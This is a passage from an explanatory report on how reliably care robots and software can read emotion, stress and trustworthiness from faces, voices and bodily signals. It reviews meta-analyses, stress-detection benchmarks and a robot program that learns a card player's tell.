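Someone who infers anger from a scowl is estimating p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. Experiments more often measure the signal's reliability, p(scowl | anger), which is how often angry people scowl. Barrett and colleagues stress this difference, which matters for a robot because it detects the scowl and has to infer the anger. They count reliability or specificity of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view that faces display emotions, 40% to 69% as moderate support and 20% to 39% as weak support.

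The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, that compared people's facial movements with a measure of their emotion. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across six emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By the review's standards, this is weak evidence that facial movements show emotion.

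Specificity is harder to judge, because most of the studies didn't report how often a face appeared without its emotion. Only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled with raised cheeks (action units 6 and 12), a smile many people take as a sign of real happiness. All eight were interacting with somebody at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Engaging with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

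Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a new version of their meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that emotions and their predicted expressions had an average co-occurrence of only 0.13 when they counted complete expressions, and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

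*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks faces and feelings are unrelated, but it is less help to a robot looking at one person. If expression and feeling both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30, the person with the stronger expression in a random pair has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

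Ordinary people in laboratories may not be very expressive. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied actors, who convey emotion for a living, in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. They used 604 published photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. 839 people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and three experts coded the actors' faces by hand because software had systematically miscoded some action units.

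The researchers scored each face against the expected one with the formula

m = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in one + action units in the other),

which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The typical score was below 0.4 for most emotions. Fear and surprise reached 0.44, happiness 0.50 and awe 0.63, though only two scenarios counted as awe. The formula is quite forgiving: with the combinations in the table above, a perfect surprised face scores 0.86 as a match for fear.

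Actors portraying anger scowled about 30% of the time, and about half of all scowls accompanied other emotions. When the researchers kept only the most intense scenarios, the average false-positive rate rose from 0.58 to 0.77, possibly because intense situations evoke several emotions at once. The study used still photographs of actors, and the emotion labels came from people who read the scenarios, so it doesn't measure how faces move in real anger. But it does undermine the idea that skilled communicators rely on a standard set of facial expressions.

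The figures also allow a rough estimate of p(anger | scowl) in a home. Anger was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenarios. If the actors scowled in 30% of those, they produced about 38 angry scowls, and a similar number came from the other 476 poses, or 8% of them. Now suppose that a person at home scowls at the same rates but is angry only 2% of the time. Then

p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.98) ≈ 0.07.

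A robot that took every scowl for anger would be wrong about 13 times in 14. The 50% figure from the photographs doesn't apply in the home because anger was much more common in the scenarios than it is there.

### The case that faces carry more than six labels can capture

Basic-emotion researchers hold that certain emotions evolved along with characteristic expressions. Many now agree that the old research programme was too narrow. *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared in the same journal as the 2019 review, argues that both sides had spent fifty years on six emotions and six standard faces, and proposes measuring many more emotions and expressions. On this view, a weak link between anger and one particular scowl mostly reflects a poor choice of what to measure.

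Cowen and colleagues ran the largest test of this reply. They showed 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes to people mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, and recorded 45,231 reactions by webcam. Viewers picked what they felt from a list of 34 emotions and rated the strength of each. Their reports varied along at least 21 separate dimensions shared by the English-language and Japanese responses, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them.

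Facial expressions predicted feelings better when the prediction used many viewers' faces. Averaged over many viewers, expressions correlated with the average feeling a video evoked at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. For amusement, disgust, joy and surprise, a model trained on all countries exceeded 0.9. With a single viewer's face, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

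The gap has a simple statistical explanation. One American viewer's reaction captured a share s = 0.145 of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. For N viewers, the share is

Ns / (1 − s + Ns),

and multiplying its square root by 0.70 gives the approximate correlation. One viewer gives about 0.27, ten give 0.56 and a hundred give 0.68. A film studio testing a trailer can recruit a hundred viewers. The care robot has one daughter in front of it and cannot average her face with those of other daughters in the same position.

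That comparison is a little unfair to the basic-emotion side, because it uses one person's face to predict what an average person felt. People who watch the same video can feel different things, and Cowen and colleagues found that their faces partly reflected those differences. In the comparison between the United States and Japan, about 70% of the variation in reported feeling that expressions explained was specific to the individual. Much of what looked like noise was therefore information about the person making the face. The researchers couldn't say how accurately a face reveals one person's feelings, because they didn't know how consistently people report them.

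In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and said what their own faces meant to them. A neural network found 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% preserved across the countries. *More than just smiling* examined spontaneous expressions and suggests that several positive emotions may have recognisable facial patterns of their own. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) describe awe as having "some degree of universality" and as a coordinated pattern of mouth and gaze movements, vocal sounds and an upward tilt of the head, most of which a camera recording only the mouth would miss.

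Critics doubt that the number of dimensions is a discovery about emotion. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* shows that different methods of analysis produce very different numbers, and it reports Barrett's objection that a technique in Cowen's earlier work favoured categories the researchers had chosen in advance. The 2024 study used a different technique, but viewers still picked from a list of 34 emotion words. The researchers also told viewers to use their faces expressively and to react so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction after people in a pilot said they had held back. It probably strengthened the link between face and feeling, and people whom a robot observes in daily life receive no such instruction. Some of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

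### Where the two sides agree

Neither side thinks a face directly shows what a person feels. Cowen and colleagues reject a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression, and Barrett and colleagues quote the basic-emotion researchers Keltner and Cordaro making the same point about facial movements and vocal cues. Barrett and colleagues also accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that facial movements carry information. Both sides find large differences between individuals, and both think six posed faces represent emotional life poorly.

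Basic-emotion researchers and Barrett disagree about where the meaning of an expression comes from. Basic-emotion researchers think an expression has a core meaning, and that culture, manners and self-control change how strongly or how often people show it. Barrett thinks a movement has no core meaning and gets its meaning from everything that occurs with it, including the situation and the rest of the body.

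If facial expressions have a core meaning, engineers should be able to make software steadily more accurate with more data, finer categories and corrections for each culture. If they don't, a program that sees only the face will stay unreliable however much training data it has. On either view, a single glimpse of a stranger's face is weak evidence of what that person feels.

### How well do the programs do?

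In a 2020 comparison, Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 short videos, about half posed and half spontaneous. Fourteen people who labelled the same videos matched the database's label 72% of the time. The best program, Emotient's Facet, matched it 62% of the time, and the weakest, from CrowdEmotion, 48%. Microsoft's program scored 53% and Affectiva's 50%.

The two best programs were nearly as accurate as the human observers on posed faces. Most programs did worse on spontaneous ones, which Dupré and colleagues attribute partly to training on posed, exaggerated expressions. In an earlier experiment they describe, a forerunner of Facet recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while human accuracy fell from 88% to 79%.

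The spontaneous set is also a poor test for the emotions that matter most at the medicine cabinet, because only 13 of its 470 videos showed fear and only 3 showed anger. Happiness appeared in 196, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42%.

Emotion recognition scores depend heavily on the test material. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* found recognition rates from 34% to 83% depending on the database, a far wider range than the 14 points between the best and worst commercial programs. People and software also tended to confuse the same emotions. The paper presents this as a reason to use automated analysis, which is sensible for predicting how a face looks to others. But shared mistakes are a problem when the aim is to learn what someone feels, because asking a human onlooker to check the software won't reveal them.

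More recent programs can beat human raters on some tests. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* tested two methods that used facial measurements from an iPhone's software to identify the emotion participants had been told to display. A simple method that averaged the movements relevant to each emotion was right 40% of the time. A second method, which compared the proportions of the movements rather than their overall size, was right 68% of the time. Three human raters scored between 52% and 65%. Because participants were following instructions, these results concern acted emotions. The study also reports almost no agreement between the raters, which is hard to reconcile with their scores, since people who are each right more than half the time must often agree.

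General-purpose models can be worse at recognizing negative emotions than positive ones. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared three generative models with people. On gestures expressing positive emotions, the models scored 64%, 80% and 85%, against 76% for people. On negative ones, they scored between 51% and 59%, against 77% for people. The researchers call this a positivity bias. A single accuracy figure for all emotions would not have shown this gap, which matters because a care robot needs to notice fear more than delight. None of the three is among today's leading models, and newer ones may do better.

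These models can also take in the surroundings, which affect how people read a face. When Le Mau and colleagues showed people a photograph together with its scenario, the ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). A model given the situation could therefore match human judgments closely while making little use of the face. For example, it might describe almost any woman asking for tablets at midnight as anxious. That could well be correct, but it would be a guess about midnight requests in general and would not help the robot tell this woman from another.

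### Voices

Speech carries emotion through words and through prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed of the voice. Older software measured features of prosody that engineers had selected by hand. Most current systems use neural networks that first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled speech, then learn to identify emotions from a smaller amount of labelled speech.

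A person's words and tone of voice can disagree, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. They can also match so closely that researchers can't tell from a test which one a program is using. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that collections of emotional speech differ in how much the words alone reveal the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. If most of the angry clips contain angry words, a program can score well using only a transcript. It may then fail to recognize fear in someone who chooses her words carefully.

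When the daughter says "he needs his tablets now" at the medicine cabinet, the words alone convey urgency. To learn more from her voice, the robot has to rely on how fast and how high she speaks, which could be much the same if she were angry or only out of breath.

In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so a program that has learned from English to treat sharp changes of pitch as signs of emotion could misread ordinary Mandarin sentences. Accents within a language also differ in melody, speed and loudness. An unfamiliar accent can cause errors in the transcript too, so the program may misjudge both the words and the tone, and the two errors may appear to confirm each other. The size of these errors varies between products, and test results from speakers of one accent don't show how well a product works for speakers of another.

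### Differences between groups of people

Cowen and colleagues measured how well a program that reads faces works across cultures. A model trained on American expressions predicted the average feelings of American viewers with a correlation of 0.70, but for Japanese viewers the correlation was 0.01, no better than guessing. A model trained on Japanese expressions did much better when applied to American viewers, with a correlation of 0.54.

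Most of the failure came from differences in intensity. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European group than in the Japanese one. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling every facial measurement x within each country:

z = (x − the country's average) / the country's standard deviation.

This correction counts a modest smile as a strong one where most smiles are small, and it raised the American model's correlation in Japan from 0.01 to 0.67. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, who each watched many videos, so the exact figures may not hold for Japan as a whole. But the improvement is too large to dismiss, and it supports the basic-emotion side's claim that cultures differ more in how strongly people express feelings than in what the expressions mean.

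The correction wouldn't work for every scale. English-language and Japanese viewers largely agreed on how pleasant the videos made them feel (a correlation of 0.74), but their reports of arousal were unrelated (−0.07). If a robot rates everyone on valence and arousal, its arousal score may mean different things depending on the language of the people who supplied the ground truth.

Care robots in nursing homes would have to read older faces than any in the test by Dupré and colleagues, where the posed faces belonged to people aged 18 to 45 and the spontaneous ones to students aged 18 to 25. Software detects muscle movements partly from the folds they make in the skin, so it may mistake an older person's permanent crease between the brows for a frown.

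Most of the people in both databases were white, with smaller numbers of Asian, Black and Hispanic participants, so an overall score can hide poor results for the smaller groups. Cowen and colleagues checked their annotations for racial bias and reported finding none. That is reassuring about their study, but commercial programs trained on other labels could still be biased.

Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles so much that a person's face hardly moves when they are amused or frightened. A program that looks for action units will find few and may report a neutral or sad state, which could describe the face fairly but misjudge what the person feels. Similarly, some autistic people express feelings in ways that non-autistic onlookers misread, and a program trained on those onlookers' labels is likely to repeat their mistakes. Dupré and colleagues tested commercial programs but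 did not report accuracy separately for either group, so their averages can't show how large these errors are.

A robot that lives with someone could apply the correction for intensity to that person alone, by comparing their face today with their face over previous weeks. This might help a man with mild Parkinson's whose smile has become small but still appears when he is pleased. It would work less well as the disease progressed. Once his face hardly moves, the standard deviation in the formula becomes very small, and dividing by it magnifies camera noise until a flicker of shadow looks like a strong expression. The robot would also have no earlier weeks to compare with when it met a visitor for the first time.

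## Can heartbeat, skin and pupils show what a person feels?

A woman who wants to hide her fear can keep her face still and her voice low, but she can't easily slow her pulse or stop her palms sweating. Engineers therefore hope that bodily signals will reveal more than expressions do. But a robot standing a metre away can measure only some of these signals, and they have many causes besides emotion.

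### What the sensors measure

Most of these signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart and supports rest. Both branches act on the heart, but only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands, so sweating is a fairly direct sign of sympathetic activity.

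| Signal | What it measures | How a robot could get it | Feasible at conversational distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | beats per minute | wearable, electrodes in a handle, camera, radar | yes, if the person keeps fairly still |
| Heart-rate variability | differences in the time between beats | wearable, electrodes in a handle | difficult |
| Skin conductance | sweat on the skin | electrodes on the wrist, fingers or palm | no, it needs contact |
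| Breathing | rate and depth | chest strap, radar, camera | yes, if the person keeps fairly still |
| Skin temperature | blood flow near the skin, and the surrounding air | wearable, thermal camera | yes, for the face |
| Pupil size | how wide the pupils are | special glasses, close-up camera | only if the person faces the camera |

Stress researchers often favour skin conductance. Two electrodes pass a tiny current through the skin, and sweat makes the current flow more easily. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, describe two parts of the signal. One is a slowly changing level, usually between 2 and 20 microsiemens, which varies with the person and the surroundings. The other consists of brief responses that take 1 to 3 seconds to rise and another 2 to 10 to fall halfway back. If a robot asked two questions in quick succession, the response to the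 first could still be fading when it asked the second.

To use this signal, the robot would need the daughter at the medicine cabinet to wear a sensor or hold a handle. Without her cooperation it is left with heart rate, breathing, the temperature of her face and perhaps her pupils. Radar can detect the small movements of the chest that come with breathing and heartbeat, even through clothing, but larger movements of the body can drown them out. Pupils change by a fraction of a millimetre, which is hard to measure in someone who keeps turning her head. (Researchers have studied pupil size as a sign of lying too, but that concerns trust and not feeling.)

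### Reading a pulse from skin colour

Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light. The change is invisible to the eye, but a camera can pick it up. The technique is called remote photoplethysmography, and a simple version has four steps:

1. Find the face and choose areas of bare skin.
2. Average the colour of those areas in every frame.
3. Remove changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, keeping, say, 40 to 180 cycles a minute.
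4. Report the strongest remaining rhythm as the pulse.

Movement is a problem because it can have the same rhythm as a heartbeat. If a woman nods once a second, the light on her face changes 60 times a minute, and the program may report a pulse of 60. In *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, Protopopov (2025) lists movement, changing light and make-up among the causes of error, and notes that researchers had tested recent methods with little movement and constant light. Protopopov's own method is designed to resist these distortions, but it works best with a camera that has had its infrared filter removed. *SkinMap* (2025) instead uses weighted areas of skin from the whole body to make the reading robust.

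Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin reflects less of it back to the camera and gives a weaker pulse signal. A nod or a flickering lamp can overwhelm that signal more easily. How much accuracy drops depends on the camera, the lighting and the method. A program that always reports the strongest rhythm as the pulse would give a dark-skinned visitor in a dim corridor a heart rate even when it had found no pulse.

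Heart-rate variability is even harder to measure with a camera. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, but the time between heartbeats often varies by only tens of milliseconds from one beat to the next, so software has to estimate what happened between frames. Research continues in controlled settings, such as the driving simulator in *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment* (2026), where the person stays in one seat.

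### Arousal, but which emotion?

Research reviewed in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links skin conductance and pupil size mainly to arousal, and heart rate more closely to valence. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* similarly concludes that programs using only skin conductance capture general arousal but do little to tell emotions apart.

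This is probably because the sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, and many emotions involve effort. A furious daughter and a terrified one may both be about to run across the room, which takes much the same blood flow and breathing.

Some basic-emotion researchers nevertheless think each emotion has its own bodily pattern, or "fingerprint". *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea against the view of Barrett, a co-author, that the body's response in each episode depends on what the person is about to do. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each of these needs different support from the heart and lungs.

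A meta-analysis pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions in healthy adults and measured the effects on the body. The table gives some of the average changes from baseline, in standard deviations.

| Induced state | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Brief skin-conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
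| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 (not significant) | too few studies | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |

(The heart-rate and skin-conductance figures for sadness repeat other entries in the paper exactly, including their confidence intervals, and may be misprints.)

Skin responses rose by similar amounts in all five emotions. Breathing sped up about as much in happiness as in sadness, although one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. It sped up more in anger than in fear, but the margins of error overlap, and studies of the same emotion disagreed widely. For both anger and fear, more than 90% of the variation in the breathing results came from real differences between studies rather than chance.

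A combination of signals might still distinguish emotions when no single one does. Siegel and colleagues tested this by training a program to identify the induced state from all the bodily changes together. It was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. Random guessing among six states would be right about 17% of the time, but 75 of the cases were anger, so a program that always answered "anger" would have done almost as well. Of the 37 fear cases, the program labelled 11 as anger and only 4 as fear.

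The meta-analysis could have missed a pattern that exists in individuals. Each case was an average from one study, more than half the measurements were missing and had to be estimated, and equipment and procedures differed between studies. But the way a study induced emotion, such as with films or imagery, explained very little of the variation. The meta-analysis doesn't test how well these signals track arousal itself, which the researchers left for separate work.

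### The case for bodily patterns

Defenders of the fingerprint view reply that emotions in a laboratory may be too weak to produce the full pattern, which would be clearer in real life. They also point to timing. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes the functionalist theory that emotions last only seconds and coordinate changes across the body to deal with a particular threat or opportunity. If emotions are that brief, averaging a signal over a minute or more could hide the pattern.

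Other evidence supports a link between bodily signals and emotions. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* relies on Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which found that most studies of anger agreed on the direction of certain changes, such as a rise in heart rate and a fall in heart-rate variability. More recently, *Are you afraid?* reported that some brain and body signals were common to several frightening scenes, while others differed from scene to scene.

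Both findings compare an emotion with a neutral baseline, so they are evidence that the body responds reliably to emotions, but not that each emotion produces a distinct response. The heart beats faster in both fear and anger, for example. *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* mentions reports of differences between particular emotions, but says that bodily responses differ more consistently between negative and positive emotions than between one negative emotion and another.

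*Beyond Valence and Arousal* addresses specificity more directly by re-analysing a program that assigns emotion labels using biological information from the face. Valence and arousal explained more than 80% of the variation in how people described their own emotions, but only 13% of the variation in the program's output. The paper concludes that the program had found information about specific emotions that those two dimensions leave out. This seriously challenges the view that bodily signals carry only arousal, but it doesn't show that a robot could find the same information in a stranger moving around a dark flat.

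### After four flights of stairs

Even arousal is ambiguous, because people become physically aroused for reasons unrelated to emotion. Several of them could apply to the daughter:

- Exercise. Climbing the stairs speeds up her heart and breathing and makes her sweat, and the effects last for some time after she stops.
- Heat and cold. An overheated flat makes her sweat and flush, while a cold stairwell cools her face.
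- Caffeine. Coffee on a late shift can make her heart pound.
- Illness. A fever raises both her heart rate and her temperature.
- Medication. Some asthma inhalers speed up the heart and cause trembling. Beta blockers slow it, so she could be terrified and have an unremarkable pulse. Opioid painkillers narrow the pupils.
- Light. Her pupils widen in the dim corridor and narrow when she enters the bright bedroom, whatever she feels.

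Even standing up, a much smaller effort than climbing stairs, can affect heart rate more than emotion does. In the pilot study *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Young Subjects Exposed to Orthostatic Posture*, young adults' heart rates rose when they stood up but not when they looked at emotional pictures. The pictures did affect other measures of the balance between the two branches of the autonomic nervous system, so a robot that measured only heart rate would have missed the emotional response.

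So a camera could measure the daughter's pulse perfectly, at 125 beats a minute, and the software could still mistake breathlessness for fear. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains that a Garmin watch withholds its stress score while it detects physical activity, although posture and time of day may still affect the scores it gives. The watch can detect the climb because it is on the wearer's wrist. The robot first sees the daughter when she is already standing still at the bedroom door, so it has no movement to detect. It could wait a few minutes for her pulse to settle, but that would be dangerous if her father's chest pain were real.

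### Testing a stress detector on new people

Much of the research on detecting stress uses WESAD, a public dataset of recordings from 15 people aged 24 to 35. They wore sensors during a neutral period, a stressful task and something amusing. Researchers test whether programs can identify which of the three was happening from short stretches of signal.

Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, compared two ways of testing such a program. In the first, they trained it on 14 people, tested it on the fifteenth, and repeated this until everyone had been the new person. In the second, they trained it on the earlier part of everyone's recordings in each state and tested it on later parts from the same people. Accuracy in the second test was above 99.7% for every signal. In the first it was much lower:

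| Signal | Accuracy on a new person |
|---|---|
| Heart's electrical activity | 83.0% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% |
| Breathing | 69.0% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% |
| Body temperature | 55.0% |
| Movement (three channels) | 75.0% to 80.0% |

The average fell from 99.9% to 72.1%. Even the lower figures may overstate how well the programs work, because WESAD contains unequal amounts of each state. *An Improved Subject-Independent Stress Detection Model Applied to Consumer-grade Wearable Devices* (2022) warns that a program can score well on WESAD by always predicting the most common state. Recall, the share of each state's cases that a program catches, avoids this problem if it is averaged equally over the states. Recall for temperature was 0.341, compared with 0.333 for a program that always gives the same answer.

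A sensor that records only chest movement was about as accurate as one that measures sweat. The programs may therefore have learned partly how people hold themselves and move during a stressful task, and a frightened person at a medicine cabinet may move quite differently.

The near-perfect scores also don't mean that a robot would read its owner almost perfectly once it got to know him, because each participant made only one recording. Neighbouring seconds of a recording resemble each other, so the program could have recognised a stretch of the session instead of a state. The largest improvement, from 55.0% to 99.9%, was for body temperature, which drifts slowly. Programs trained on the heart signal also did very well when Oliver and Dakshit gave them temperature readings from the same people, although the two signals look nothing alike. This too suggests that the programs may have recognised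 the session. Oliver and Dakshit caution that their data can't separate the benefit of knowing a person from the effects of a single session.

They also scaled the signals differently in the two tests. The program compared each signal with the person's own average if the person was familiar, and with the averages of the other 14 people if the person was new. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in people's resting levels. As with faces, a robot could learn the old man's resting levels but not a visitor's, and the old man's may change when a doctor changes his prescription.

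The labels are also questionable. *Stress Classification and Personalization* (2021) reports that one WESAD participant looked forward to the stress task and was cheerful during the recording. The dataset still labels that recording "stress" because the label describes the task rather than the participant's feelings.

### Stress scores in daily life

Researchers can make a better comparison in daily life, because they can ask people how they feel while a watch takes readings from their bodies. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), reports results from 781 students in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered four short surveys a day. The researchers compared each answer about stress with the watch's average stress score, from 0 to 100, in the half hour around the survey.

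The watch's score had almost no relationship to the stress students reported. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. The watches and surveys agreed more on sleep, though still modestly. The corresponding figure was 0.26 when the researchers compared how well students thought they had slept with how long the watch recorded them sleeping.

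Each extra point of reported stress, on a scale from 1 to 7, added 0.49 points to the watch's score. Going from the lowest answer to the highest would add about 3 points, whereas evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning scores at the same level of reported stress. The relationship between reported stress and the watch's score also differed between students. If those differences follow a bell curve, then for about 35% of students the watch's score would tend to fall as reported stress rose.

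The surveys may partly explain the mismatch. They measured stress with a single question, and students mostly gave low answers, which left little variation for the watch to match. The watch's formula is secret, and an unusually large share of its scores were at or below 25, the top of its "no stress" range. Siepe and colleagues also suggest that the watch and the students were measuring different things, both called stress. They cite an earlier study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. In Leiden University's article on the research (2025), the researchers say the wearable data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

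Excitement is another possible explanation. *Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 students for 28 days, asking about their emotions five times a day. The Garmin score was associated with moderately and highly intense positive moods but not with highly aroused negative ones, according to *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of such studies. A care robot using that score might become cautious because the daughter was delighted to see her father. The review also covers *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, by Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, in which plain heart rate had the strongest association with reported stress and the Garmin score added very little.

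Wearables seem to detect stress better when it lasts for weeks. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* describes two studies. In one, a program classified chronic stress from social tension with 79% accuracy in 140 healthy women, using heart rate along with sleep, activity and smoking. In the other, a program used skin conductance and movement to tell with 69% accuracy whether office workers' stress had gone up or down. A robot that lives with someone might use such methods to notice weeks of stress, but they would not help it judge a visitor in the first minute.

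### Does adding more sensors help?

In the laboratory, combining signals often raises accuracy. *Generalizable machine learning for stress monitoring from wearable devices* (2022), a review, found that every WESAD result above 90% used both skin conductance and a heart measure, while programs that lacked one of them stayed below 86%. Liu and Ning, however, consider the improvement marginal given the extra computation and the burden of wearing several sensors, and they cite work in which skin conductance alone matched or beat a combination.

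Neither comparison shows what happens in someone's home. The 2022 review found that very few of the studies had tested their programs on a completely new dataset. Liu and Ning did this for skin conductance, training programs on some of five datasets and testing them on another. They found that success depended heavily on how closely the training recordings resembled ordinary life, and less on the number of datasets pooled.

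Extra sensors help most when their errors have different causes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a visitor is frightened, and that a fast pulse, fast breathing, sweating and a flushed face are each three times as common in frightened people as in calm ones. If the robot treats the four signals as independent, it multiplies the odds of fear by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the probability from 5% to about 81%.

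But climbing the stairs could have caused all four signals, and the robot counted them as four separate pieces of evidence. If the signals are about as common in calm people who have just climbed four flights as in frightened people, they are almost no evidence of fear, and the chance that the daughter is afraid should stay near 5%. A stairwell sensor that recorded her running up a minute earlier would do more to prevent this mistake than a fifth measurement of her body, though it wouldn't show whether she ran because she was afraid.

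## Does a person's emotional state show whether to trust them?

Even if the software correctly infers that the daughter at the medicine cabinet is frightened, the robot still has to determine whether her fear is a reason to distrust her. She may be afraid for her father, or afraid of a man in the hallway who sent her in for the drugs. She may be in pain, or she may be stealing the tablets and worried about getting caught. Calmness is no more reliable, since a nurse, a practised thief and a daughter who has confidently picked up the wrong box can all be calm.

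How far fear should change the robot's trust depends on how common it is among people with bad intentions, compared with people with good ones. In Bayes' rule, this comparison is a ratio:

odds of ill intent after the reading = odds before × p(fear | ill-meant) / p(fear | well-meant).

If 60% of thieves and 60% of worried relatives are frightened at midnight, even a perfect reading of fear should not change how much the robot trusts someone. In an emergency, nearly every honest relative will be distressed, but someone who has planned a theft may not be, so the robot should trust a distressed person slightly more.

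Fear may be more useful for judging competence or coercion than honesty, because a frightened person can misread a label and someone acting under threat is likely to be afraid. But the best-known experiments on this question test whether a person's face, gestures or body reveal a lie.

### How well do people catch liars?

The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that when the stakes are high, a liar's real feelings leak out in very brief facial expressions. A later account, four-factor theory, added that visible signs can also come from general arousal, mental effort and attempts at self-control. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, report that deception researchers now hold the leakage theory in low regard. Most have also abandoned four-factor theory, after a 2003 analysis suggested that most signs of lying are faint and unreliable. Some engineers still build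 on these ideas. *LegalEye*, a courtroom lie-detection project from late 2025, cites the principle that deception causes arousal as a reason to think automated detection can work.

People without training or equipment are barely better than chance at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis, found that 24,483 judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their advantage over chance was real and about as large as a typical effect in social psychology, but it would be little help in deciding whether to trust one person.

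*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off too few signs for anyone to use. Software could correct the first problem but not the second. The 2003 analysis favours the second explanation.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Software trained on onlookers' opinions about who was lying would therefore partly learn who looked incompetent. Emotional expressions also influence first impressions and can bias how much people trust someone, according to *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior*. A robot trained on people's opinions about trustworthiness might therefore distrust frightened people simply because the people who labelled its data did.

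### A robot that looked for a tell

Poker players try to find an opponent's "tell", a habit that gives away a bluff. *Your Robot is Watching* (Surendran and Wagner, 2019) describes a program designed to find tells automatically. Surendran and Wagner used the card game Verish Ne Verish, in which players lay cards face down and announce what they are, truthfully or not. They simplified the game so that a player put down one card and named its suit, and the opponent answered either "I think you are telling the truth" or "I think you are lying".

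The program starts with no assumptions about what a tell looks like. It records a player's movements in each round as a sequence, S, such as left hand to head, then a turn to the right. From the rounds so far, it counts how often each sequence has come with a lie and estimates

p(lie | S) = p(S | lie) × p(lie) / p(S).

A player might hide a tell among other movements, so the program also scores every shorter run within the sequence. It starts each count at one so that it doesn't rule out a run just because that run hasn't appeared yet. It then picks the run most likely to be the tell and trusts the player whenever that run is missing.

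Surendran and Wagner first tried the program on simulated players, who made the same sequence of movements whenever they lied. Over 15 games of 50 rounds, its accuracy was about 95%, compared with 49% for random guessing. This shows that the program can find a consistent tell, but the simulated players were programmed to have one.

The program did poorly when the tell changed. In ten more simulated games, Surendran and Wagner switched to a new tell after round 25. The program had found the first tell within 15 rounds in nine of the ten games, but it found the second in only two games before they ended. By the switch, it had 25 rounds of evidence for the old tell, and it could outweigh that evidence only by making mistakes. Surendran and Wagner expect it would have found the new tell given more rounds, but a real opponent who knew about the program could change habits again.

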